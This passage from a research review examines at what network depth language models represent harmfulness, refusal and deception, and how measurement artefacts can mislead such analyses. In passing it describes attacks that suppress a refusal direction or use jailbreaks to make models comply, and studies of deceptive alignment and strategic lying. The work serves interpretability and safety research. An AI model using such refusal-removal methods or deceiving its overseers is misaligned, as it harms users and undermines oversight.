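Shi and colleagues then removed parts of the layer that produces the jump. Without its MLP, large activations still appeared but faded in deeper layers. Removing the rescaling step before the MLP made the large activations much smaller, but they persisted.

Massive activations do not always form in a single layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that Qwen2.5 7B builds them in two early layers. They also found that one or a few late layers cancel these activations by adding values of the opposite sign. A measure that responds to massive activations would therefore show two sharp transitions, one near each end of the network, even if no concept formed at either.

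The findings for Llama also differ. Shi and colleagues put the jump at layer 7 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the same model, *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), which uses matrix entropy to help choose layers, found a sharp drop in entropy right after the first layer. The ablation in the closely related Llama 3 8B also points to the first layer. The norm may grow in several steps, and the studies may have identified different ones.

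Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, showed that the jump does not require meaningful input. They gave Llama 3.2 1B sequences of five random tokens from its vocabulary, and the first token still developed massive activations in the second layer's MLP. In one sequence, coordinate 894 of the MLP's input for the first token was 8.8, while the other 2,047 coordinates were all below 2 in absolute value.

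They then fed vectors of random numbers to the MLP. The output contained massive activations when they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. Their analysis also shows that the output grows roughly with the square of coordinate 894 once that coordinate is large, which helps explain how one layer can produce such an abrupt change. Since random vectors express no concept, this sharp transition occurred without a concept forming.

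The location of the jump depends partly on chance during training. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia 410M trained from different random seeds and found that no two copies shared any of their three largest coordinates. The layer where massive activations first appeared also varied with the seed across the training runs they studied. Researchers could use this variation to test a claim that the jump coincides with the formation of a safety concept. If the jump moved between copies of a model but the concept became readable at the same layer in each, the two would be unlikely to have a common cause.

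A similar collapse occurs in Evo, a model trained on DNA. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports that at layer 11, the norms of some tokens surge and the variance concentrates in fewer directions.

### A false jump in an order parameter

Object Integrity, the order parameter that Alpay and Kilictas proposed, is also sensitive to extreme coordinates because it compares the sum of a vector's absolute values with its length. The following numbers are illustrative and were not measured from a model.

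Take a vector of 4,096 random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Their absolute values average 0.798, so the sum is about 3,268, the length is about 64, and $\Omega$ is about 0.20. Now set one coordinate to 200. The sum rises only to about 3,467, but the length rises to about 210:

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{3{,}467}{64 \times 210} \approx 0.74$$

| Size of the one large coordinate | $\Omega$ |
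|---|---|
| About 1, like the others | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.74 |
| 600 | 0.90 |

A layer can make the order parameter jump without adding a concept, for example by adding 200 to the same coordinate of every vector. A linear probe then needs only a different constant to make the same predictions as before. The separation curve doesn't change, because both group averages move by the same amount and the spread stays the same.

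In this illustration, a single coordinate that grows from 160 to 600 reproduces the jump from 0.69 to 0.90 that Alpay and Kilictas reported for MiroThinker-30B. They do not state which tokens they sampled or whether they excluded the first token. But the first token alone probably doesn't explain their result, because the jump came at a relative depth of 0.42, later than most massive activations appear, and first tokens are usually too small a share of a text to move the average that far.

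Extreme coordinates on other tokens could explain the jump in MiroThinker-30B. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes massive activations, which occur only on specific tokens, from outlier dimensions, which have extreme values for most inputs. Outlier dimensions are most common in the last layer, but similar ones occur in earlier layers. To test whether they caused the jump, a researcher could remove the largest coordinates and recompute $\Omega$.

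### Features that stay readable through a collapse

Measures based on covariance have a similar weakness when the sample mixes tokens from different positions. For example, vectors with 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, have a participation ratio of 4,096. Adding 1,000 to one coordinate in 1% of the vectors raises that coordinate's variance to about 9,900 and lowers the participation ratio to about 2, even though the other 99% of the vectors are unchanged.

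*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found such a collapse in real models and tested what information could still be read from the representations. It counted how many directions were needed to explain 90% or 95% of the variance at each layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count fell sharply to very low values in the middle layers and rose again just before the output. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2, it declined gradually. The sharp drops coincided with extreme coordinate values, which reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

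Linear probes for grammatical features such as tense and number were still 90% to 100% accurate on English text at almost every depth. These features were readable before, during and after the collapse, so the collapse did not mark where they formed. Steering was less effective in the compressed layers, however. Safety concepts could also behave differently from grammatical features.

### Does the compressed phase have a function?

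Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that the compression valley is more than a side effect of one long vector. In their account, called Mix-Compress-Refine, the model works in three phases:

- **Mix**, from a relative depth of 0 to about 0.2. Attention is spread widely, and tokens gather context from one another.
- **Compress**, from about 0.2 to 0.85. Massive activations appear, and many heads attend mainly to the first token. Its contribution to their output is close to zero, so these heads do almost nothing.
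- **Refine**, from about 0.85 to 1. The tokens' norms become more similar, and many heads focus on particular positions, such as the previous token.

The account fits the depths at which different tasks work best. On 32 tasks that use a model's vectors to classify, group or search for texts, performance peaked at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75, where it was about 10% to 20% higher than in early and late layers. Linear probes for sentiment and for answers to multiple-choice questions also did best in the middle layers, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the output. On this account, compression discards irrelevant detail and makes broad features easier to read. Massive activations could therefore be relevant to where a safety concept becomes readable, even though they do not encode the concept.

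The evidence for that role is weaker than the evidence that massive activations lower the entropy. The compressed phase covers about 65% of the network, so many tasks would peak inside it by chance. The ablation experiments measured norms, entropy and sinks, but not whether probes got worse when the compression disappeared. The sinks also reduce the exchange of information between tokens but don't stop it. In Haim and McNamee's calendar experiments, changing the month in the input still changed the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers.

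Activations this large also don't seem necessary for predicting text well. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed in how they rescaled vectors. Adding a rescaling step after each attention module and MLP cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the share of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8. The comparison covered only perplexity, sinks and activation size, so the modified models might still have compressed their representations in another way.

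The first token can still influence refusals. Shi and colleagues set coordinates of its vector to zero just before attention in fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B. When they zeroed all of them at the layer where massive activations emerge, the score on XSTest, a test for unnecessary refusals, rose from 66 to 80, while accuracy on one maths test fell from 43% to 38%. The first token's vector contains no information about the request, so this result can't mean that the model represents harmfulness there. Therefore, even if an intervention at the layer of a sharp transition changes refusals, that is not enough to show that a safety concept forms at that layer.

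### Which measures are exposed, and how can researchers check?

The intrinsic-dimension peak that Cheng and colleagues found largely avoids these problems. Their calculation did not include the first token, and a large value that is the same in every passage cancels out of the distances between last tokens. Massive activations are also unlikely to explain the peak on their own, because they appear even for random tokens, whereas the peak shrank when the team shuffled the words.

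The protection is incomplete. A passage may end in a full stop, which can have massive activations. An outlier dimension could also dominate the distances if its value varies from passage to passage.

| Measure | What can distort it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix entropy of one prompt's tokens | One very long vector, usually the first token's | Drop the first token, or scale every vector to the same length |
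| Object Integrity | Any extreme coordinate | Remove the largest coordinates |
| Participation ratio or effective rank over many tokens | A few vectors with extreme coordinates | Drop first tokens and delimiters, then remove extreme coordinates |
| Intrinsic dimension of last tokens | Massive activations on some last tokens, or an extreme coordinate that varies | Compare the last tokens' norms, and remove extreme coordinates |
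| Separation curve | An extreme coordinate that varies within the groups | Remove that coordinate |

Which check works depends on the measure and on where the extreme values are. In the 20-token example, scaling every vector to the same length brings the entropy back from 0.085 to 3.0, but it doesn't change Object Integrity ($\Omega$), because multiplying a vector by any number changes its sum and its length by the same factor. Removing the large coordinate brings $\Omega$ back from 0.74 to 0.20. Dropping the first token helps if only that token is extreme, but not if an outlier dimension affects most tokens.

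Removing extreme coordinates can also discard real information, so researchers should compare the result with that of removing the same number of coordinates at random. They need to identify the extreme coordinates separately in each model, since these differ even between copies of a model trained from different random seeds.

If a transition disappears after these checks, extreme activations produced it, but a transition that remains may still be unrelated to any safety concept. A more direct test would repeat the ablation in Llama 3 8B and train new probes for harmfulness at every layer, with and without the massive activation. If harmfulness became readable at the same depth in both cases, the entropy collapse could not be the cause.

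## At what depth do harmfulness and refusal appear?

Probes can distinguish harmful from harmless requests within the first few layers of a language model, before the dimension peak begins. Signs of refusal appear later, mostly in the middle layers. The early result may not mean that the model has a concept of harm, because a probe can score well by recognising words such as "bomb".

### Probes succeed within a few layers

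In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They merged three published collections of malicious questions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write ordinary ones. At each layer they recorded the last token's vector and trained two classifiers on it, a linear probe and a nonlinear network with 100 neurons.

Both classifiers did no better than guessing on the embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. After one layer their accuracy approached 80%, and within a few layers it exceeded 95%. Base models gave much the same results as chat models. Zhou, Yu and colleagues conclude that models learn to recognise unethical requests when they first train on text, and that safety training only teaches them how to respond.

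The team also tried a harder task with three classes: harmless prompts, malicious prompts and jailbreaks, which disguise a malicious request to get the model to comply. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The table gives the accuracy for three of the ten chat models.

| Model | Classifier | Embeddings | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
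| Llama 2 7B | linear | 31% | 85% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| | nonlinear | 33% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | linear | 31% | 39% | 62% | 88% | 98% |
| | nonlinear | 33% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | linear | 31% | 72% | 77% | 82% | 90% |
| | nonlinear | 33% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

In Mistral, the information reached the last token in the first layer, but it could not be decoded well with a linear probe until the fourth. The depth of onset therefore depends on the classifier, even in this simple case. Onset is early with either classifier. The fourth layer is at a relative depth of 0.13 in Mistral, and the linear probe passed 95% in Llama 3 70B after six of the 80 layers.

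The classifiers' score on the embeddings is weaker evidence that they cannot overfit than Zhou, Yu and colleagues suggest. Every prompt in this experiment was in the model's chat format, so the last token's embedding was always the same. The linear probe scored exactly 31.3% in all ten models, as it would if it gave every prompt the same answer. A classifier cannot overfit identical vectors, but it may still overfit the vectors one layer later, which differ between prompts.

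### Does the probe read harm or wording?

A linear probe could probably separate harmful from harmless prompts even in a network with random weights, if the harmful prompts in the training and test sets share vocabulary. Each word in such a network still has its own vector, and attention still adds a mixture of these vectors to the last token. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64, so the probe can give "bomb", "hack" and "cake" nearly independent weights.

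Maruyama and Pace found this pattern in Olmo 3 7B, using 39 copies of the model that its developers had saved throughout training and released. They computed concept directions at layer 15 for seven kinds of harm, such as violence, financial crime and violation of privacy. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, as in the experiments by Arditi and colleagues. On new prompts from the same collections, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher in the earliest copies, including those close to random initialisation. The AUROC stayed near the maximum for the rest of training.

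They then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. In the earliest copies, the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rose during training, with some abrupt jumps, and was high again in the final chat model. Much of the early score therefore came from vocabulary, while the trained model represented something that did not depend on the exact wording.

Rewording leaves much of the sentence structure in place, so Maruyama and Pace also used harmful prompts paired with harmless versions of the same sentence. On these pairs, the randomly initialised model scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and scores then rose more steadily with training. When they used harmless prompts that had also been paraphrased, scores were again high early in training. The paraphrasing had given the harmless prompts a different style, which the probe could use to tell them from the harmful ones.

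The experiments by Zhou, Yu and colleagues have the same weakness. Their malicious questions came from published collections and their ordinary ones from two language models, so the two groups could differ in style as well as in harm. The similar scores of base and chat models do not rule out style as an explanation, since both kinds of model received the same questions. Running the matched-pair test at every layer would give a better estimate of the onset. Maruyama and Pace used only layer 15, which had given the highest AUROC in the final chat model, so their study shows when in training the scores become trustworthy but not at what depth.

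### A direction can separate prompts without controlling refusal

Attackers can make an open model comply with harmful requests by finding the direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ on average and editing the model's weights to suppress it. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) defended against this attack by training models to keep refusing while making the two groups of prompts overlap along that direction.

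At layer 8 of Llama 3.2 1B, the concept direction ranked new prompts with an AUROC of 0.997 before this training and 0.488 after it, which is no better than guessing. The squared distance between the two averages fell from 5.06 to 0.05. Yet the best linear direction, which also takes the spread of the vectors into account, still had an AUROC of 0.999 after training.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the group averages differ by 0.1 in one coordinate, where the standard deviation is 1, and by 0.05 in another, where the standard deviation is 0.005. The concept direction points mainly along the first coordinate, where the difference is small relative to the noise, so its AUROC is about 0.54. A probe that reads only the second coordinate makes almost no mistakes, because the averages there are ten standard deviations apart. A fall in the distance between the averages,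 and hence in the separation curve, therefore doesn't prove that a concept is no longer linearly accessible.

Brugere and colleagues also report that the best separating direction already distinguished the two groups at the first layer of the "untrained" model, and they conclude that it tracks the prompt's content rather than refusal. Their "untrained" control seems to be the ordinary chat model before their own training, not a network with random weights. An intervention supports their conclusion. In the undefended model, suppressing the concept direction raised a harmfulness score for the model's replies from 0.08 to 0.54, while suppressing the best separating direction raised it only to 0.40. In the defended model, suppressing either direction left the score below 0.04. A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of almost 1 on a direction that has little influence on whether the model refuses.

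#### Rules for choosing a layer

The layer that a study reports also depends on the rule for choosing it. The following separation values are invented.

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

If shuffled labels give a separation of about 0.3, the separation for harmfulness exceeds that baseline by layer 4. It grows fastest between layers 12 and 16 and is highest at layer 28. Any of these could reasonably be called the depth at which harmfulness appears.

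Brugere and colleagues used the level of separation, either averaging it over all the layers they measured or focusing on the layers where it was highest. One variant excluded layers where separation was no better than with shuffled labels. In Llama 3.2 1B, the distance between the averages was 0.72 in layers 1 to 5, 2.37 in layers 6 to 10 and 5.44 in layers 11 to 15. Choosing layers by largest distance would favour late layers, although part of the increase may only reflect longer vectors.

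A rule that picks the layer where the difference grows fastest is closer to the idea of a depth transition, and it is less likely to select a late layer merely because the difference has accumulated. But every uneven curve has a steepest part, so finding one doesn't establish that a transition occurred. The critical depth that Alpay and Kilictas proposed has the same problem. The rule's result needs to be compared with results from shuffled labels or matched prompts before it can be interpreted.

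### Harmless requests that models refuse

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. These requests help researchers tell whether a model's internal representations track dangerous-sounding wording, actual harmfulness, or refusal.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes at every layer of three chat models, using 100 malicious and 100 ordinary prompts. The probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt well across the layers, but they classified most of a further 100 harmless prompts, drawn from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, as malicious.

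The probes may have learned to detect alarming words, which both kinds of prompt contain. Or the models may represent the alarming but harmless prompts as harmful, which would explain why they refuse them. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the probes weren't trained to distinguish these prompts from malicious ones. A probe along another direction might still separate the two kinds of prompt accurately.

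In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted the last-token vectors of Llama 2 7B Chat along the two directions with the most variance at each layer. At layer 13, a relative depth of about 0.4, malicious prompts and harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused formed visibly different groups. The groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers.

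One interpretation is that the model represents the difference in harmfulness midway through its layers, and that the decision to refuse, which is the same for both groups, dominates later. The plots alone cannot establish this because they show only two of 4,096 dimensions, so groups that overlap in the plot could still be perfectly separable by a linear probe. Training a probe on these two kinds of prompt at every layer would test whether the distinction disappears or just accounts for less of the variance.

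### Refusal in the middle layers

To see when a response begins to take shape, Zhou, Yu and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the last token's vector at every layer and read the resulting words. In the early layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, the words were meaningless. Between about layers 16 and 24 of 32, they began to express approval for ordinary requests and rejection for malicious ones. The last layers turned these into the opening words of a reply. The corresponding base model produced no such words in its middle layers, tending instead towards formatting words such as "answer", whatever the request.

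Across seven chat models, jailbreaks succeeded less often when different malicious prompts produced similar words in the middle layers. The correlation was −0.81 for jailbreaks but only −0.52 for undisguised malicious requests, and seven models is a small sample. The output matrix may also detect refusal later than it forms, because it reads only information that is already in the form of upcoming words.

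Arditi and colleagues searched for a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models. They computed a candidate direction at every layer and at every formatting token after the request. They scored each candidate by how strongly adding or removing it affected refusal, and by how little removing it changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests. They considered only the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the output might just encode a word such as "I" that usually opens a refusal.

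| Models | Layer chosen / total layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 15/24, 17/32, 23/40, 62/80 | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
| Yi 6B, 34B | 20/32, 37/60 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Gemma 2B, 7B | 10/18, 14/28 | 0.56, 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | 14/32, 26/40, 21/80 | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B | 12/32, 25/80 | 0.38, 0.31 |

The median relative depth is 0.56, but the range is wide, and the depth differs even among the three Llama 2 models. Eight of the 13 values lie between 0.2 and 0.6, where intrinsic dimension peaked in most of the models Cheng and colleagues studied. That band is half of the range Arditi and colleagues could choose from, so about 6.5 of the 13 values would fall in it by chance.

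These depths also don't show where refusal first appears, because the procedure picks the most effective direction rather than the earliest one that works. Neighbouring layers may do almost as well. Some choices were marginal. In Llama 3 70B, adding the chosen direction raised the average log-odds of a refusal to only 0.13, close to an even chance, compared with 7.7 in Llama 3 8B. The team also removed each direction at every layer, so the layer in the table is where they measured the direction, not necessarily where the model computes refusal.

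Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety-related refusals were more alike than the rest. But steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis of finer features suggested that all the kinds share a core set of features, while additional features shape the style of the refusal. The depth at which one kind of refusal appears might therefore be the depth of the shared core, of the features specific to that kind, or of a mixture.

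### Why safety training can create a gap that probes miss

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified a small group of adjacent "safety layers" in the middle of chat models that are crucial for distinguishing malicious from ordinary queries. They first found signs of these layers in how the vectors for different queries vary from layer to layer. Baek explains in a seminar presentation of the work that a gap between the two kinds of query appears in models with safety training but not in their pretrained versions.

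This seems to contradict Zhou, Yu and colleagues, whose probes worked about as well on base models, but the two methods measure different things. Comparing whole vectors shows how large a difference is relative to everything else in the vectors, while a probe can ignore all but the coordinates it needs.

Suppose that harmless prompts have vectors very close to (10, 0) and harmful ones have vectors very close to (10, 1). The cosine similarity between the groups is 0.995, which makes them look almost identical, yet a probe that reads the second coordinate is always right. Now suppose that safety training moves the harmful vectors to (10, 10). The cosine similarity drops to 0.71, and the probe is still always right. If real models behave like this, safety training amplifies, in the middle layers, a distinction that a linear probe could already detect. A sharp change in cosine similarity would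 then mark the depth at which the distinction is amplified, and the distinction could first appear much earlier.

### Copying weights from a safer model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) asked which weights make a model refuse. They used two pairs of models, one pair with a 28-layer Qwen architecture and the other with a 32-layer Llama architecture. Only one model in each pair had safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and counted how many malicious requests the resulting hybrid refused. They used 30 requests from each of three collections, all of which the safety-trained model had refused and its partner had answered.

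| Weights copied | Qwen pair: refusals out of 30 in each collection | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| MLP, all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| Both, first half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Both, second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

Copying the MLP weights transferred far more refusal than copying the attention weights. In the Qwen pair, it also made the hybrid wrongly refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests, compared with none when only the attention weights were copied. In the Llama pair, the first half of the network accounted for nearly all the refusal that either half could transfer, whereas in the Qwen pair the second half transferred refusal at least as well as the first.

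The team then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. Starting from the model without safety training, they copied in whichever block increased refusals most, and repeated this until they had copied them all. In all six searches, one for each pair and collection, the first block copied was layers 8 to 11, counting from 0. This block spans relative depths of about 0.29 to 0.43 in the Qwen pair and 0.25 to 0.38 in the Llama pair. Within it, layer 8 had the largest effect.

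For Llama, this agrees well with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. They measured it in Llama 3 8B in the vectors that enter layer 12, directly after the block that Zong and colleagues identified in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The agreement is suggestive because the two methods have little in common, as one analyses activations and the other exchanges weights. But this is only one case, because the Qwen architecture in the other pair has no counterpart among the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied.

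The six searches also provide less evidence than six separate models would, and the blocks' effects were not additive. In five of the six searches, copying another block at some point reduced the number of refusals, and some subsets of blocks worked better than the whole set. A block's effect therefore depends on which other blocks are present, so its position in the search is not a fixed measure of its importance.

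Even a perfectly consistent result would only show where the model turns a recognised threat into a refusal, which may be well after the layer at which a probe can detect the threat. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the linear probe was 98% accurate after three layers, the strongest refusal direction came at layer 14, and words of rejection appeared from about layer 16. This order would be expected if the model first gathers information about the request and then uses it to decide on a response. However, the probe's early accuracy may reflect the wording of the requests.

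### The answer depends on the token

All the depths so far were measured at one token near the end of the prompt, but Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal are clearest at different tokens. Among the positions they examined, vectors grouped by harmfulness only at the last token of the request. Chat models also refused far fewer harmful requests when the formatting tokens after the request were missing, so refusal seems to form at those tokens in some models.

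Differences in token position complicate the comparison between models in the work of Arditi and colleagues. The best refusal direction came from the last token in nine of the 13 models, from the first formatting token after the request in both Llama 3 models and Yi 6B, and from the second-to-last token in Gemma 2B. The relatively early layers for Llama 3 might therefore reflect the choice of token as much as the depth at which those models process refusal.

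Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the signal for refusal, but some left the signal for harmfulness strong. *HARC* (2026) describes attacks as suppressing both signals before the model begins to write, and proposes training that ties the two directions together across the prompt and the response. A probe for harmfulness at the end of the request could catch some attacks that a probe for refusal would miss, but only if the attack leaves the harmfulness signal intact.

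#### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its final answer, so it might distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one before the reasoning or before the answer. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, compared these two points in three models. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for harmful and harmless prompts at the last token before the reasoning and the last token before the answer.

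Harmful and harmless prompts were only weakly separated at any depth before the reasoning, but their similarity fell substantially in the deeper layers before the answer. Because separation within the same model varies by token, a researcher who looked only at the start of the reasoning might conclude that these models hardly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because it usually rewards a safe answer and gives little weight to the reasoning. A simpler possibility is that, by the time the answer begins, the model's input also includes its own reasoning, which may already state that the request is illegal. The team measured cosine similarity, so a probe might still have separated the prompts before the reasoning began.

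The weak early separation also doesn't reliably lead to unsafe reasoning. On one collection of harmful requests, the reasoning and the answer conflicted on safety in 26% of responses from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The figure was zero for GPT-oss-20B, although its vectors showed the same contrast between the two tokens.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, followed refusal from token to token. They derived a refusal vector $v_\ell$ for each layer of an ordinary chat model and applied it to a reasoning model from the same family. The strength of refusal at token $t$ is the average over all $L$ layers:

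$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_{\ell,t}\cdot v_\ell$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$. While the models read a harmful prompt, the signal in the reasoning model partly matched that in the chat model. At the first token the models wrote, it stayed strong in the chat model and dropped sharply in the reasoning model. The gap between the two widened by 189% of the average signal strength in an 8-billion-parameter pair based on Llama and by 100% in a 14-billion-parameter pair based on Qwen, but by only 20% in a smaller Qwen pair.

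The models usually began their reasoning with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. Yang and colleagues tested whether the first word matters by forcing the reasoning to start with a single safety-related word. The share of harmful requests that led to unsafe responses fell from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The refusal signal therefore seems to drop at a point where the model's behaviour is easy to change. Because $S_t$ averages over every layer, it cannot show whether the drop begins in the early, middle or late layers.

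## At what depth does deception appear?

In language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, instructions to lie and instructions to be honest produce clearly different representations starting at a relative depth of about 0.25 to 0.4. Representations of true and false statements separate at about 0.4 to 0.5. But these results come mostly from models instructed to lie, and the depth at which a probe can first detect deception that serves a goal is much less clear.

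A refusal can be recognized from the reply alone, but a lie can look exactly like a mistake. Labelling a reply as a lie therefore requires evidence that the model represents the truth internally but outputs something else.

| Kind | Example | What the label requires |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The model reads "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" | A check of the statement against the facts |
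| Error | The model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia | A check of the answer against the facts |
| Trained falsehood | Researchers fine-tune a model on wrong answers, and it goes on giving them | A check of the answer, and knowledge of the training data |
| Instructed lie | A user tells the model to lie, and it denies a fact that it otherwise gives correctly | A check of the answer, and evidence that the model knows the truth |
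| Strategic deception | The model hides an illegal trade so that its managers won't find out | The same evidence as for an instructed lie, and evidence that the falsehood serves a goal |

### True and false statements

Early probes for truth often failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated this in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They plotted each layer's vectors along the two directions with the most variance. In Llama 2 13B, the plots showed no clear separation between true and false statements in the early layers. The two groups separated rapidly in the early-middle layers, and later for statements with a more complicated structure, such as two claims joined by "and". A linear probe might have detected the difference in earlier layers than the plots did.

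The direction that separated true from false also changed with depth. The direction for plain statements was at first opposite to the one for their negations, then at right angles to it, and finally the same. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". Later layers could represent a more abstract feature that matches truth in both. If so, a probe trained on plain statements would rank negated ones backwards in early layers and correctly in late ones, so the depth at which it starts to work would depend on which statements the researcher tests.

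Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting plausible text. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than guessing on datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely, so plausibility alone can't explain the results. But Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception from their definition of truth. In their terms, a model that obeys a request to answer incorrectly is complying, although its answer is false.

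### Errors and intrinsic dimension

Researchers have also tried to detect wrong answers from geometry alone. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated a separate dimension for each answer from the distances $Q_1, \ldots, Q_T$ to its $T$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat m = \left(\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ln\frac{Q_T}{Q_j}\right)^{-1}$$

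With $T=2$, this is the TwoNN formula applied to a single point. Yin and colleagues added a correction for uneven density and applied the method to Llama 2 models answering questions from four datasets. Wrong answers had a higher estimated dimension than right ones, for example 12.0 compared with 8.7 on one set of trivia questions. When the prompt contained no examples, using the dimension to tell wrong answers from right ones gave an average AUROC of 0.75 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.76 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

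The average dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Detection performance rose and fell in the same way one or two layers later, so the team used the layer just after the dimension peaked. They suggest that a model first gathers information and then takes another layer or two to turn it into a sign of truthfulness.

The score probably does not measure a local property. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours in datasets of 2,000 answers, and detection was best when the number of neighbours approached the size of the dataset. At that scale, the score depends on where an answer lies relative to all the other points.

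The method also did badly in a later comparison. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.53 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.56 in Mistral 7B Instruct, where guessing would score 0.5. Llama's score was low partly because the model often kept writing after it had answered, which made the last token a poor place to look. But Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, and its score was still low. The two studies also used different rules for deciding which answers were wrong.

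Wang and colleagues had more success using dimension to choose a layer and then training a nonlinear classifier on that layer. Going from input to output, their rule chooses the layer where dimension first peaks, but skips a peak if dimension then climbs steadily to a higher value within the next seven layers. The rule needs no labels. The table compares it with three alternatives on five question-answering datasets.

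| Rule for choosing the layer | Mean AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mean AUROC, Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| First lasting dimension peak | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Lowest validation error of a trained classifier | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Straightest path from token to token | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |

The first peak did as well as a rule that requires labels and training at every layer. The layer with the highest dimension was often a poor choice because it could lie very near the output. On two summarisation datasets, the first peak again did best.

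This is evidence that a geometric change can predict which layer to read. However, none of the seven rules in the main comparison was to take the middle layer, which might do nearly as well. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the labels covered only errors. An error detector could miss a lie, since a lying model may have computed the correct answer.

In one test, dimension also did not track how well deception could be detected. Detection improved markedly when the team read the last token of the first sentence instead of the last token of the whole answer, but the dimension at the chosen layers hardly changed.

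### Models trained to give wrong answers

One way to control the labels is to train a model on falsehoods. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two copies of each of five models using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The "honest" copy trained on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the "dishonest" copy trained on plausible wrong answers.

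Zolfaghari calls the result synthetic dishonesty. It is not strategic deception, because the dishonest copy may have no representation of the correct answer to suppress.

Linear probes were then used to distinguish the two copies by their activations, averaged over all the tokens of each text. In four of the five models, the AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers.

| Model | Best layer and AUROC | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC on MMLU questions | AUROC on reworded questions | Lowest effective rank |
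|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 (1.000) | 0.81 | 1.000 | 0.58–0.59 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 (1.000) | 0.84 | 1.000 | 0.52–0.53 | 1.06 |
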